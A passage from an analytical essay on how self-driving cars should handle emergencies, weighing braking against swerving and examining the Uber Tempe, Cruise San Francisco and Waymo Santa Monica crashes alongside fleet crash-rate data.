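A driving system can estimate p better in some places than in others. Hidden ditches and unknown kerb heights are good reasons to stay off a verge, but they are little reason to avoid an empty lane beside the car that its sensors have tracked for several seconds. An oncoming lane is harder to judge, as Davnall points out, because the sensors must cover a much greater distance and pick up less detail that far away. For an empty lane in the car's own direction, though, treating p as unknown is often a mistake, and the case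 for always braking is weaker.

### When other vehicles are involved

Davnall claims a firm result only for crashes that involve no other vehicle, so the result does not cover the case of the cyclist with a car in the oncoming lane.

In one harder case, a lorry leaves its lane and heads for the self-driving car. Braking the car does little about the lorry's momentum. If the lorry is far enough away and the kerb is low, Davnall accepts that the car may do better to mount the kerb and then stop. Braking is still unlikely to make things worse, because it gives the lorry driver more time to correct and lets the car turn more tightly.

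In another case, a tarpaulin blows into the car's path while a large lorry follows too closely. An emergency stop could cause a serious crash to avoid a harmless one, so the car should brake more gently and hit the tarpaulin. But Davnall is reluctant to let software decide which objects are safe to hit, because every car running it would repeat the same mistake. Davnall concludes that an emergency stop is "at least good enough to be worth considering" as a policy for such cases, a much weaker claim than the one about single vehicles.

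### Gerdes's proposal

Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, looks to traffic law for an answer. He worked on the problem with engineers at Ford, whose policy is to always follow the law. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes and the engineers wanted to know whether that policy applied to automated driving, and when a car could ethically break a traffic rule.

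*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel, Gerdes and colleagues, 2022) sets out the full proposal. Drivers owe every other road user a duty of care, which means taking reasonable care not to hit them. A self-driving car must not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. If a cyclist swerves in front of it, the car should do everything physically possible to avoid the cyclist, but it may not steer into somebody who was obeying the law. The car does not compare the number of people on each side or the value of their lives.

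Traffic rules rank below this duty. The car may break one if four conditions hold:

- Breaking the rule is necessary to avoid an imminent collision or make it less severe.
- No lawful manoeuvre would avoid the collision.
- The software predicts that obeying the rule would do more harm.
- The manoeuvre does not breach the duty of care to anyone else.

These conditions follow the legal defence of necessity, which can excuse someone who breaks a law to prevent a greater, imminent harm. D'Amato and colleagues also cite a 2016 Texas judgment that drivers commit no offence if they prudently leave their lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed out of a bike lane. California's jury instructions cite a case in which ordinary care included swerving as well as braking, where reasonable. Davnall writes that road law in many major jurisdictions supports a policy of not swerving, but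 these American examples support swerving in some circumstances.

To turn the principles into software, engineers draw boundaries around the car. The duty of care envelope marks the minimum acceptable distance to other road users, given the car's speed, the grip and what others can reasonably be expected to do. The collision envelope lies at or just outside the car's bodywork, with an allowance for sensor error. When the planner predicts that something will enter the collision envelope, it looks for a trajectory in this order:

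1. It tries to avoid the collision while obeying traffic law and keeping the minimum distance from everyone.
2. If it cannot, it accepts passing too close to the hazard itself.
3. If that fails, it considers breaking a traffic rule, as long as the car can return to lawful driving or reach a safe state by the end of the plan.
4. If no permitted trajectory avoids the collision, it brakes and steers as hard as it can to soften the impact, still keeping its distance from everyone else.

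D'Amato and colleagues apply this to a pedestrian who steps into a two-lane road divided by a double yellow line. If the oncoming lane is empty, the self-driving car may cross the line to avoid the pedestrian. If another car is coming, the self-driving car stays in its lane, brakes as hard as possible and hits the pedestrian.

Gerdes and Davnall would both have the car brake in its lane if another car is coming. If the oncoming lane is empty, Gerdes would let the car take the third option and swerve into it, but Davnall would not. Gerdes's position seems more reasonable when the car can see that the lane is clear. It doesn't justify swerving into an area the sensors cannot see, which D'Amato and colleagues note a court could treat as negligence.

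Suppose the car could save the pedestrian by passing slightly too close to an oncoming driver, who would only have to brake. Under the strict rule, the planner must reject that trajectory, even though it would probably hurt nobody. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that their principles do not guarantee the best outcome, and that an overly cautious envelope can rule out feasible escapes. The number of third options therefore depends on how cautiously engineers set the envelope.

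### Why philosophers still use the dilemmas

Some philosophers conclude from arguments like these that designers of self-driving cars can learn nothing from trolley cases. Johannes Himmelreich, for example, doubts that a car could face a real trolley dilemma. A car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice could probably avoid the dilemma, and one going much faster would probably lack the control to carry out its choice.

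Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies that trolley cases would be useful even if they never happened. The ideal gas law describes many real gases well, even though no real gas is ideal. Similarly, a simplified case can isolate a feature of an action and show whether it matters morally.

In one of Keeling's cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can either brake, in which case the crowd will die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, who will die instead. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, which suggests that doing harm differs morally from allowing it.

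The obvious objection is that real crashes involve risk, while trolley cases assume certainty. Keeling answers with the standard rule for decisions under risk, which is to choose the action with the highest expected value:

expected value = Σ (probability of each possible situation × value of the outcome in that situation)

Sensors and physics can help estimate the probabilities, but they cannot determine how much worse it is to hit a bystander on the pavement than a person who ran into the road. They also cannot determine H_s and H_b in the comparison between swerving and braking. Keeling is right about this, and Gerdes's proposal is a good example. D'Amato and colleagues defend their refusal to trade one person's safety for another's partly by citing Thomson's work on the trolley problem.

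Keeling makes only a modest claim for trolley cases. They will not make cars better at avoiding crashes, and Keeling rejects programming cars with algorithms that take such cases as inputs. In *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, Königs (2022) goes further and distrusts people's reactions to individual cases. Most people think it is wrong to push a heavy person off a footbridge to stop a trolley, but a majority accept dropping the same person through a trapdoor. Königs would rely on more general principles, for example that people who travel by car should not shift their risks onto cyclists and pedestrians.

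Lawlor (2022) asks how to justify telling a car not to swerve while accepting that a bystander may divert the trolley. Part of an answer is that swerving uses grip the car needs for braking and can cause a skid, while diverting the trolley in the thought experiment does neither.

### What automated evasive steering can do

Davnall's argument also depends on how well a machine can swerve. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) simulated a lorry blocking a T-junction, varying the approaching car's speed from 30 to 72 km/h and its warning time from 0.25 to 2.95 seconds. Across 1,165 combinations on a high-grip road, braking alone avoided 45% of collisions, while a planner that could also steer or drift (slide under control) avoided 81%. The planner also reduced the average impact speed from 18.9 km/h to about 9 km/h.

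Warning time mattered more than skill. No strategy avoided more than 27% of collisions with 0.7 seconds of warning or less, but the steering strategies avoided all of them with more than 1.3 seconds. When the car had one second of warning and the friction coefficient was below 0.3, it could not avoid a collision at any speed tested.

The comparison may understate how well braking works. Arab and colleagues report that braking alone never worked above about 56 km/h, but their stopping formula, v/(2μg), gives a required warning time of only about 0.8 seconds at that speed on a high-grip road. The simulated braking may have been weaker than the formula implies, or the faster runs may not have included longer warnings.

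In *Dodging the Moose*, Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues (2026) tested evasive steering on a real electric car. Their main planner used model predictive control, a common method that replans continually. It normally starts from its previous plan, but that plan is a poor starting point when an obstacle suddenly appears. The car's computer also had time for only ten rounds of improvement. The researchers therefore added a simple fallback based on steering aside as fast as the car can.

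In the hardest test, the car was travelling at 7 metres per second, about 25 km/h, and the obstacle was 1.4 seconds away. To clear it, the car needed 95% of the sideways movement that full steering could produce in that time. The main planner missed this escape and found no feasible solution, but the fallback found one and the car got past. The test does not show that the car had to swerve, because braking at 8 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 3 metres, and the obstacle was nearly 10 metres away.

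Software can also control a car at the much higher speeds of racing. *Stability Control for Real World Testing in Autonomous Racing* (2026) reports about 40 hours of track time without a crash or a spin. The car's best lap was within a second of one that the former Formula One driver Daniil Kvyat had set in the same type of car less than two hours earlier. In one incident, the car applied too much throttle out of a left turn and began to spin. The stability system detected the slide and reduced the steering angle, and the car recovered.

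This weakens the claim that a sharp manoeuvre is always very risky, at least for a machine built to control slides. But a racing car on a closed circuit does not have to allow for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. Arab and colleagues also assumed that the car's sensors had found every obstacle, so their results are little evidence of how often the gap a car steered for on a public road would be clear.

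## Two emergencies the software misread: Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

Davnall's rule and Gerdes's proposal both cover what a car should do once its software has recognised a danger. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023, the software misread the scene, and simple ways to avoid or reduce the harm went unused. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, write that these two crashes were enough to shut down self-driving programmes, but caution that such crashes may not be typical. Counting only crashes that a person would have reported to the police, Waymo's driverless cars in their data had 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

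### Tempe, March 2018

Shortly before 10 pm on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, a wide, lit road with no crosswalk at that point. A Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test its driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. A safety driver was at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away.

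Uber's software predicted where an object would go from a typical goal for that type of object and from the object's tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already found it. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, for example, was normally to continue along that lane. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's tracking history. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

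| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
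| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

Herzberg was crossing from left to right throughout, but until the last 1.2 seconds the software always predicted that she would stay still or travel along the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough, because Uber had not programmed the software to assume that pedestrians away from a crosswalk intended to cross. The software could predict such a crossing only from a pedestrian's observed movement, and only if the label stayed the same.

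At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner found a path to the right of the object, which would have worked if the object had been stationary. But Herzberg was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later she was blocking that path.

### Why the Uber car did not brake

The software now detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking force faster than the system normally allowed. Uber had designed the system to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because false alarms might make the car brake violently for no reason. This delay, which Uber called action suppression, gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the system did not alert the driver when the delay began.

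After that second, the system could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently. In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The safety driver took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

Uber's rule therefore prevented hard braking when a collision was unavoidable, exactly the case in which Davnall recommends it.

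At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from where it hit Herzberg. Police tests showed that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. The brakes would have needed a few tenths of a second to take hold, so without the lost second the car would probably have hit her at 10 to 20 mph instead of 39.

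Removing the delay alone would not have achieved this, because Uber also let braking increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Under that limit, a car that started braking at once would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its way, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

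Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

### What an attentive driver could have done

The best option in Tempe was to slow down early. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, 74 metres from where it hit Herzberg. Braking at 2.7 metres per second squared, about a third as hard as in an emergency stop, would have stopped it in that distance.

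The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. The driver would not have needed to know whether the shape ahead was a person, a bicycle or both to see that it was crossing the road and would probably keep moving. Uber's software did not assume, as people do, that an object is still the same object after they change their minds about what it is.

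The safety driver in Tempe was looking down for five of the last six seconds before the crash, while a phone in the car streamed a television show. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors. It also pointed to automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to an automated system that rarely fails. The crash is therefore evidence against relying on a person to intervene at the last moment, as well as against Uber's software.

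Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed and to allow it to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing anywhere. It removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable crash, quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could build up, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also put a second person in each test car and used a camera to check whether the person at the wheel was watching the road.

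Uber then simulated the crash with the software it was using in September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This suggests that saving her did not require better sensors, though a company's rerun of a crash it has already studied is weak evidence of how its software would handle a different one.

### San Francisco, October 2023

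Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless robotaxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, one of them hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her along the road. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of Exponent's report in a filing to a California regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the published material into a single timeline. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that this material shows Cruise in the best possible light.

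The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. When the light turned green, both set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman stepped onto it against her signal, walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her briefly on its bonnet and roof, then threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver later fled.

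When she landed, the robotaxi was about 6.5 metres from the point of impact, travelling at 18.4 mph and still gaining speed. It hit her 0.78 seconds later at 18.6 mph. Its software had sent the first braking and steering commands only 0.25 seconds before the impact. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact with her underneath.

### Could the robotaxi have missed her?

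Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her only if its software had ordered braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. That was the moment she landed, and no driver or machine reacts instantly. Swerving offered no better chance, since moving 2 metres aside takes about 0.82 seconds even with strong cornering. Once she was on the ground, earlier braking could probably only have made the impact less severe.

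The robotaxi had a better chance to avoid the pedestrian earlier, when the Nissan struck her in view of the robotaxi's cameras, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. If the robotaxi had begun braking within 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's impact, it would have stopped short of her. Exponent suggests that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to that impact, but this is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own stopping calculation.

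Exponent also concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It allows 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop, for a total of more than 2.9 seconds. But a braking car would have taken longer to reach her than one that kept its speed, so the driver would have had more than 2.9 seconds to stop. By Exponent's figures, a driver who saw the Nissan hit her and braked within 2.1 seconds would have stopped in time. Only the quickest drivers in Exponent's range would have reacted that fast, so its conclusion may still hold for most people.

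The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian also pointed to a possible collision almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her. The software checked whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path but not whether they might hit each other. A driver who sees someone stranded in front of a moving car can lift off the accelerator without knowing exactly what will happen next.

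Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for speeding up before this, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph in the 2.6 seconds the woman spent crossing its lane. It sped up because its software predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to deal with a surprise. California law also requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

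After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the software tracked her only intermittently. The robotaxi eventually braked because it detected something in the road ahead, but by then the software was no longer tracking a pedestrian.

### How pulling over dragged her

The robotaxi stayed still for about a twentieth of a second, then pulled forward and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

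This was a minimal risk manoeuvre, which Cruise had added to get cars out of traffic after a problem. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, the subsystem that detected a collision also chose the response. In many cases the car would pull over, and in others it would stay where it was. Cruise's software treated this kind of side impact as less serious than a frontal one, so the response was to pull over rather than make an emergency stop.

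The software used an object's last tracked position to work out which part of the car had touched it. The woman was so low and close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar sensors. They could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.

An error in the car's map made this worse. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong. Cruise's software also failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, but that made no difference at this stage because, after a collision, it treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person.

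One of the robotaxi's side cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. A wheel spun as her body held the car back. The difference in wheel speeds eventually triggered a fault response, and the car stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without that response, Koopman notes, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The better option was to stay still, which required no tire grip, free space or quick reactions. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. A driver who had just seen someone fall in front of the car, felt a bump and lost sight of the person would probably realize that the person was under the car.

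Remote assistance staff connected to the robotaxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them, and suggests that criticism of stalled Cruise cars blocking streets may have influenced the design. Staying put can also be dangerous, as it was when robotaxis stopped during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise said a car with the updated software would have remained stationary in the same incident. The recall addressed the car's behaviour after a collision but not its failure to anticipate one in the next lane. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not told officials about the dragging. By January 2025 Cruise had stopped operating.

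### Imagination or understanding

Cruise may not have anticipated a crash like the one in San Francisco. Koopman reports that its staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the car could have tracked the woman through the first impact. Cruise estimated that, without the software update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At that rate, a fleet with the same fault would have between two and 20 such collisions in 200 million miles, the distance Waymo's cars have driven.

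Engineers cannot list every event that rare, but they could have prevented the dragging without foreseeing this one. Koopman proposes that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it, however they got there.

The hazard in Tempe was even easier to foresee. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber used moving dummies to train the drivers for this hazard but did not prepare its software for it.

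Of the five places where a driving system can lose an option, both systems failed mainly at understanding. In Tempe, Uber's braking rules then blocked the best remaining response. Cruise's software came closest to a failure of imagination in San Francisco before the robotaxi hit the woman, when it did not allow for a collision between two other road users.

A planner that could find more options would not have corrected either misreading. Uber's planner did generate an evasive manoeuvre, but because the software treated Herzberg as stationary, the plan was to steer in the direction she was walking.

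## The Santa Monica collision of January 2026

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica, California, hit a running child after it apparently detected her at once and braked hard. She reported minor injuries. In the Tempe and San Francisco collisions, by contrast, the software had misread what was in front of the car. Waymo cited the Santa Monica collision as evidence that its cars react quickly, while critics asked why the car had not already been going more slowly.

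### What happened on 24th Street

The most reliable account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which gives preliminary findings that draw on video from the car and a school surveillance camera. At about 8:30 am, the robotaxi dropped off a passenger on Pearl Street, at a stop sign in front of an elementary school. It then turned left into 24th Street with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly through the gap between it and the tall SUV ahead, a Chevrolet Suburban.

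The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911. The car did not pull over until the agent later directed it to the side of the road, whereas the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco had pulled over without human instruction.

The NTSB gives no impact speed. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

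Swerving would not have helped. The queue filled the space to the car's left, and the girl was running to its right. Even with strong cornering, a car at 17 mph travels 6.2 metres while it moves 2 metres sideways, but it can brake to a stop in 3.6 metres.

But the girl had come from the car's left and was almost past it when it hit her. If the car had arrived a fraction of a second later, it might have missed her, as the Volvo did in most of the simulations of the Tempe crash.

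As of early September 2026, the NTSB had published nothing beyond these preliminary findings and had not determined a probable cause.

### Where the figure of 14 mph comes from

Waymo also estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. An impact at that speed has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. The estimate comes from Waymo's reference driver model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which represents a sober driver who is already looking towards the hazard.

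The model must first determine when this driver would respond. In a laboratory, researchers can start a clock when a light comes on, but a traffic conflict often has no such clear beginning. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), Waymo's researchers start the clock at the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. Surprise then builds up much as it does in Schumann and colleagues' model, and Waymo (2022) notes that drivers therefore respond more quickly to a sudden threat than to a gradual one. A child running out from behind an SUV is a very sudden threat.

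In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) then choose the model's manoeuvre by simulating braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeping whichever turns out best. A real driver has to choose without knowing the result.

If the driver only brakes, simple physics gives the impact speed:

(impact speed)² = v² − 2a(d − vt)

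Here v is the approach speed, d is the distance to the girl when she becomes visible, t is the delay before braking starts, and a is the deceleration. Waymo's post gives neither d nor t, but the speeds it gives show how much later the simulated person braked. At 8 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.2 metres. The simulated person began braking about 2 metres after the robotaxi did, which is roughly a quarter of a second at 17 mph.

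This is a generous estimate of human ability. If the robotaxi took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds to start braking, the simulated person took about 0.6 to 0.8. Drivers in the Iowa experiment took an average of 1.14 seconds just to move a foot to the brake. At 17 mph, a driver that slow would have hit the girl before braking.

### How far to trust the model

Waymo's researchers fitted the model to recordings of real near-crashes in which the driver was looking at the hazard. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that nobody drives this well all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. They argue that the model is a demanding benchmark because it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% in simulations of real fatal crashes.

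That result supports using the model as a high standard, but it does not show that the model's timing is right for a child who runs out from behind an SUV. Over such short distances, if the simulated person had braked a tenth of a second earlier, the impact speed would have been about 12 mph instead of 14, and a tenth of a second later, it would have been about 16. Kusano and colleagues also say that applying the model to some scenarios requires expert judgment.

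The model leaves out how the driver approached the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between staying out of a conflict and responding to one that has already begun, and uses the model to study only the response. In Santa Monica, the simulated driver seems to have started at the robotaxi's speed of 17 mph.

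### Caution before the child appeared

NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the collision. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car showed "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians around. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. NHTSA says the SUV that hid the girl was double-parked, while the NTSB says it was waiting in line at a stop sign. Either way, a driver had reason to expect children between the cars.

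Phil Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise crash, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the car should be compared with a careful and competent driver who slows down when the surroundings look risky. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, he points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than older ones but much worse safety records. He thinks a careful driver would have slowed down or avoided the street altogether.

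The speeds Waymo published are enough to estimate how much slower the car needed to go. Suppose it had started braking at the same distance from the girl and just as hard. Constant braking over a fixed distance always reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the initial speed. The car would therefore have stopped before reaching her if:

v² < 17² − 6² = 253, or v < 15.9 mph

The deceleration cancels out, so this result does not depend on how good the brakes were. The assumed value of 8 metres per second squared affects only the stopping distances in the table.

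| Approach speed | Distance needed to stop | Result if braking starts 3.2 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 7.8 m | Hits her at about 19 mph |
| 20 mph | 5.0 m | Hits her at about 12 mph |
| 17 mph | 3.6 m | Hits her at about 6 mph |
| 15 mph | 2.8 m | Stops about 0.4 m short |
| 12 mph | 1.8 m | Stops about 1.4 m short |

The table slightly understates the benefit of going slowly, because a slower car covers less ground before its brakes come on. A car that had driven more slowly since the corner would also have been farther back when the girl ran out. Waymo's speeds are approximate, so the threshold could be a little higher or lower than 15.9 mph.

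Slowing down slightly beforehand was therefore probably a third option. It would have caused little delay, since driving 100 metres at 15 mph instead of 17 takes less than two seconds longer.

A human driver would have needed to approach even more slowly, at roughly 12 to 14 mph, to stop in time, because Waymo's model implies that a human would take an extra quarter-second to react. Someone driving past the school at 12 mph could have avoided the girl despite slower reactions, which supports Koopman's argument.

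Many real drivers would have been going faster, though. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco argues in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more. Measuring how fast people drive on 24th Street at drop-off time would show which comparison is more realistic.

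Cars also cannot pass every parked vehicle in a city slowly enough to stop for anyone who might appear from behind it. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a car can go no faster than about 11 mph if it must be able to stop for someone who appears 3 metres ahead, and about 5 mph if the person appears 1 metre ahead. A driving system therefore has to judge where a hidden pedestrian is likely, and a street beside a school at 8:30 on a Friday morning offers some of the clearest clues.

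Waymo has not made public how its software used those clues. NHTSA asked the company how it maps school zones and determines their speed limits, and how its cars detect groups of children. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release its video of the collision.

### The dispute over the speed limit

Some early accounts concluded that the robotaxi was speeding. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* reported, after a visit to the area, that the limit was 15 mph when children were present. But the article assumed that the collision happened on Pearl Street, directly in front of the school, and a note added later said it was probably on 24th Street.

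The NTSB has since placed the collision in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of the 15 mph zone. The 17 mph speed was well within the limit there.

Newton argues in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the car had probably exceeded 15 mph moments earlier, while still inside the slower zone. That is possible, but the published facts do not establish it. The car had just turned a corner and may have been accelerating. At a gentle 1 metre per second squared, it would have gone from 15 to 17 mph in 6.4 metres, about the distance between the end of the slower zone and the point where it had to react. Newton also writes that investigators found no evidence of speeding, but the preliminary findings do not address whether the car was speeding.

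The signs matter more to Waymo's legal position than to the girl's safety. The danger from hidden children did not fall when the limit rose to 25 mph, and California's basic speed law forbids driving faster than is prudent, whatever the posted limit. A planner that uses the posted limit as its target speed would have raised that target from 15 to 25 mph once the car passed the boundary.

### Crash rates across Waymo's fleet

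One collision reveals little about whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo compared its cars' record over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with human crash data and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

The result depends on the crash rate used for human drivers. People do not report every crash to the police, whereas American rules have required companies to report even very minor contact involving a driverless car. Waymo's researchers therefore added an estimate of unreported crashes to the police figures in earlier comparisons. By one estimate, about a third of American injury crashes in 2019 went unreported, so the true number would be 1.5 times the police count. If the 82% figure includes an adjustment of that size, removing it would reduce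 the figure to about 73%.

Teoh and colleagues, whose work the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supported, avoided this adjustment by leaving out the Waymo crashes that a person would probably not have reported to the police. Their 68% reduction comes from about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Both the Waymo and human figures exclude freeways.

In the table, a relative rate of 1 means that Waymo's cars and human drivers crashed equally often per mile. The 95% interval is the range of relative rates that the data support reasonably well.

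| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Relative rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Crashes with a known injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Driving into the back of another vehicle | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Collision with a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The evidence for fewer crashes overall is strong, and the 81% reduction in injury crashes is close to Waymo's own figure. The evidence on pedestrians is much weaker, because with only one pedestrian crash, Waymo's true rate could be far below the human rate or well above it. The data also cannot show how Waymo's cars compare on deaths. No deaths occurred in the study period, but human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over the same distance.

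Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on just two crashes.

Some of the fall in injuries has little to do with driving skill. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The figures for human drivers also cover wider areas than Waymo served. Although Teoh and colleagues are independent of Waymo, they had to rely on its mileage figures, because no national rule requires companies to publish them.

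The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it is easier than beating NIEON, which models a driver who is always sober and attentive. Neither comparison tests whether a car slows down near a school as a careful person would. Koopman expects it to take years to learn the net effect of robotaxis on safety at scale, and he expects the public to judge them one incident at a time meanwhile. Those incidents include Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses.

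### Simulations of past fatal crashes

Deaths are rare enough that researchers also study them through simulation. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then reran each crash with Waymo's software in place of one of the human drivers.

When the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, it prevented every crash without any urgent manoeuvre. For example, someone who runs a red light at high speed causes a conflict that a law-abiding car would never start. The software prevented 82% of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

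The 2026 paper, also by Waymo's researchers, compares the software with NIEON in 16 conflicts of the second kind. NIEON avoided ten collisions, made five less severe and made no difference in one. Waymo's software reduced the total risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON, and did better in all 16 conflicts.

These results suggest that ordinary good driving can prevent many deaths without any improvisation. But Scanlon and colleagues took their scenarios from crashes that people had failed to avoid, which leaves out cases where almost any person would have coped and the software would not. The Cruise robotaxi failed in this way when it pulled over with a woman underneath it.

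### What an average can hide

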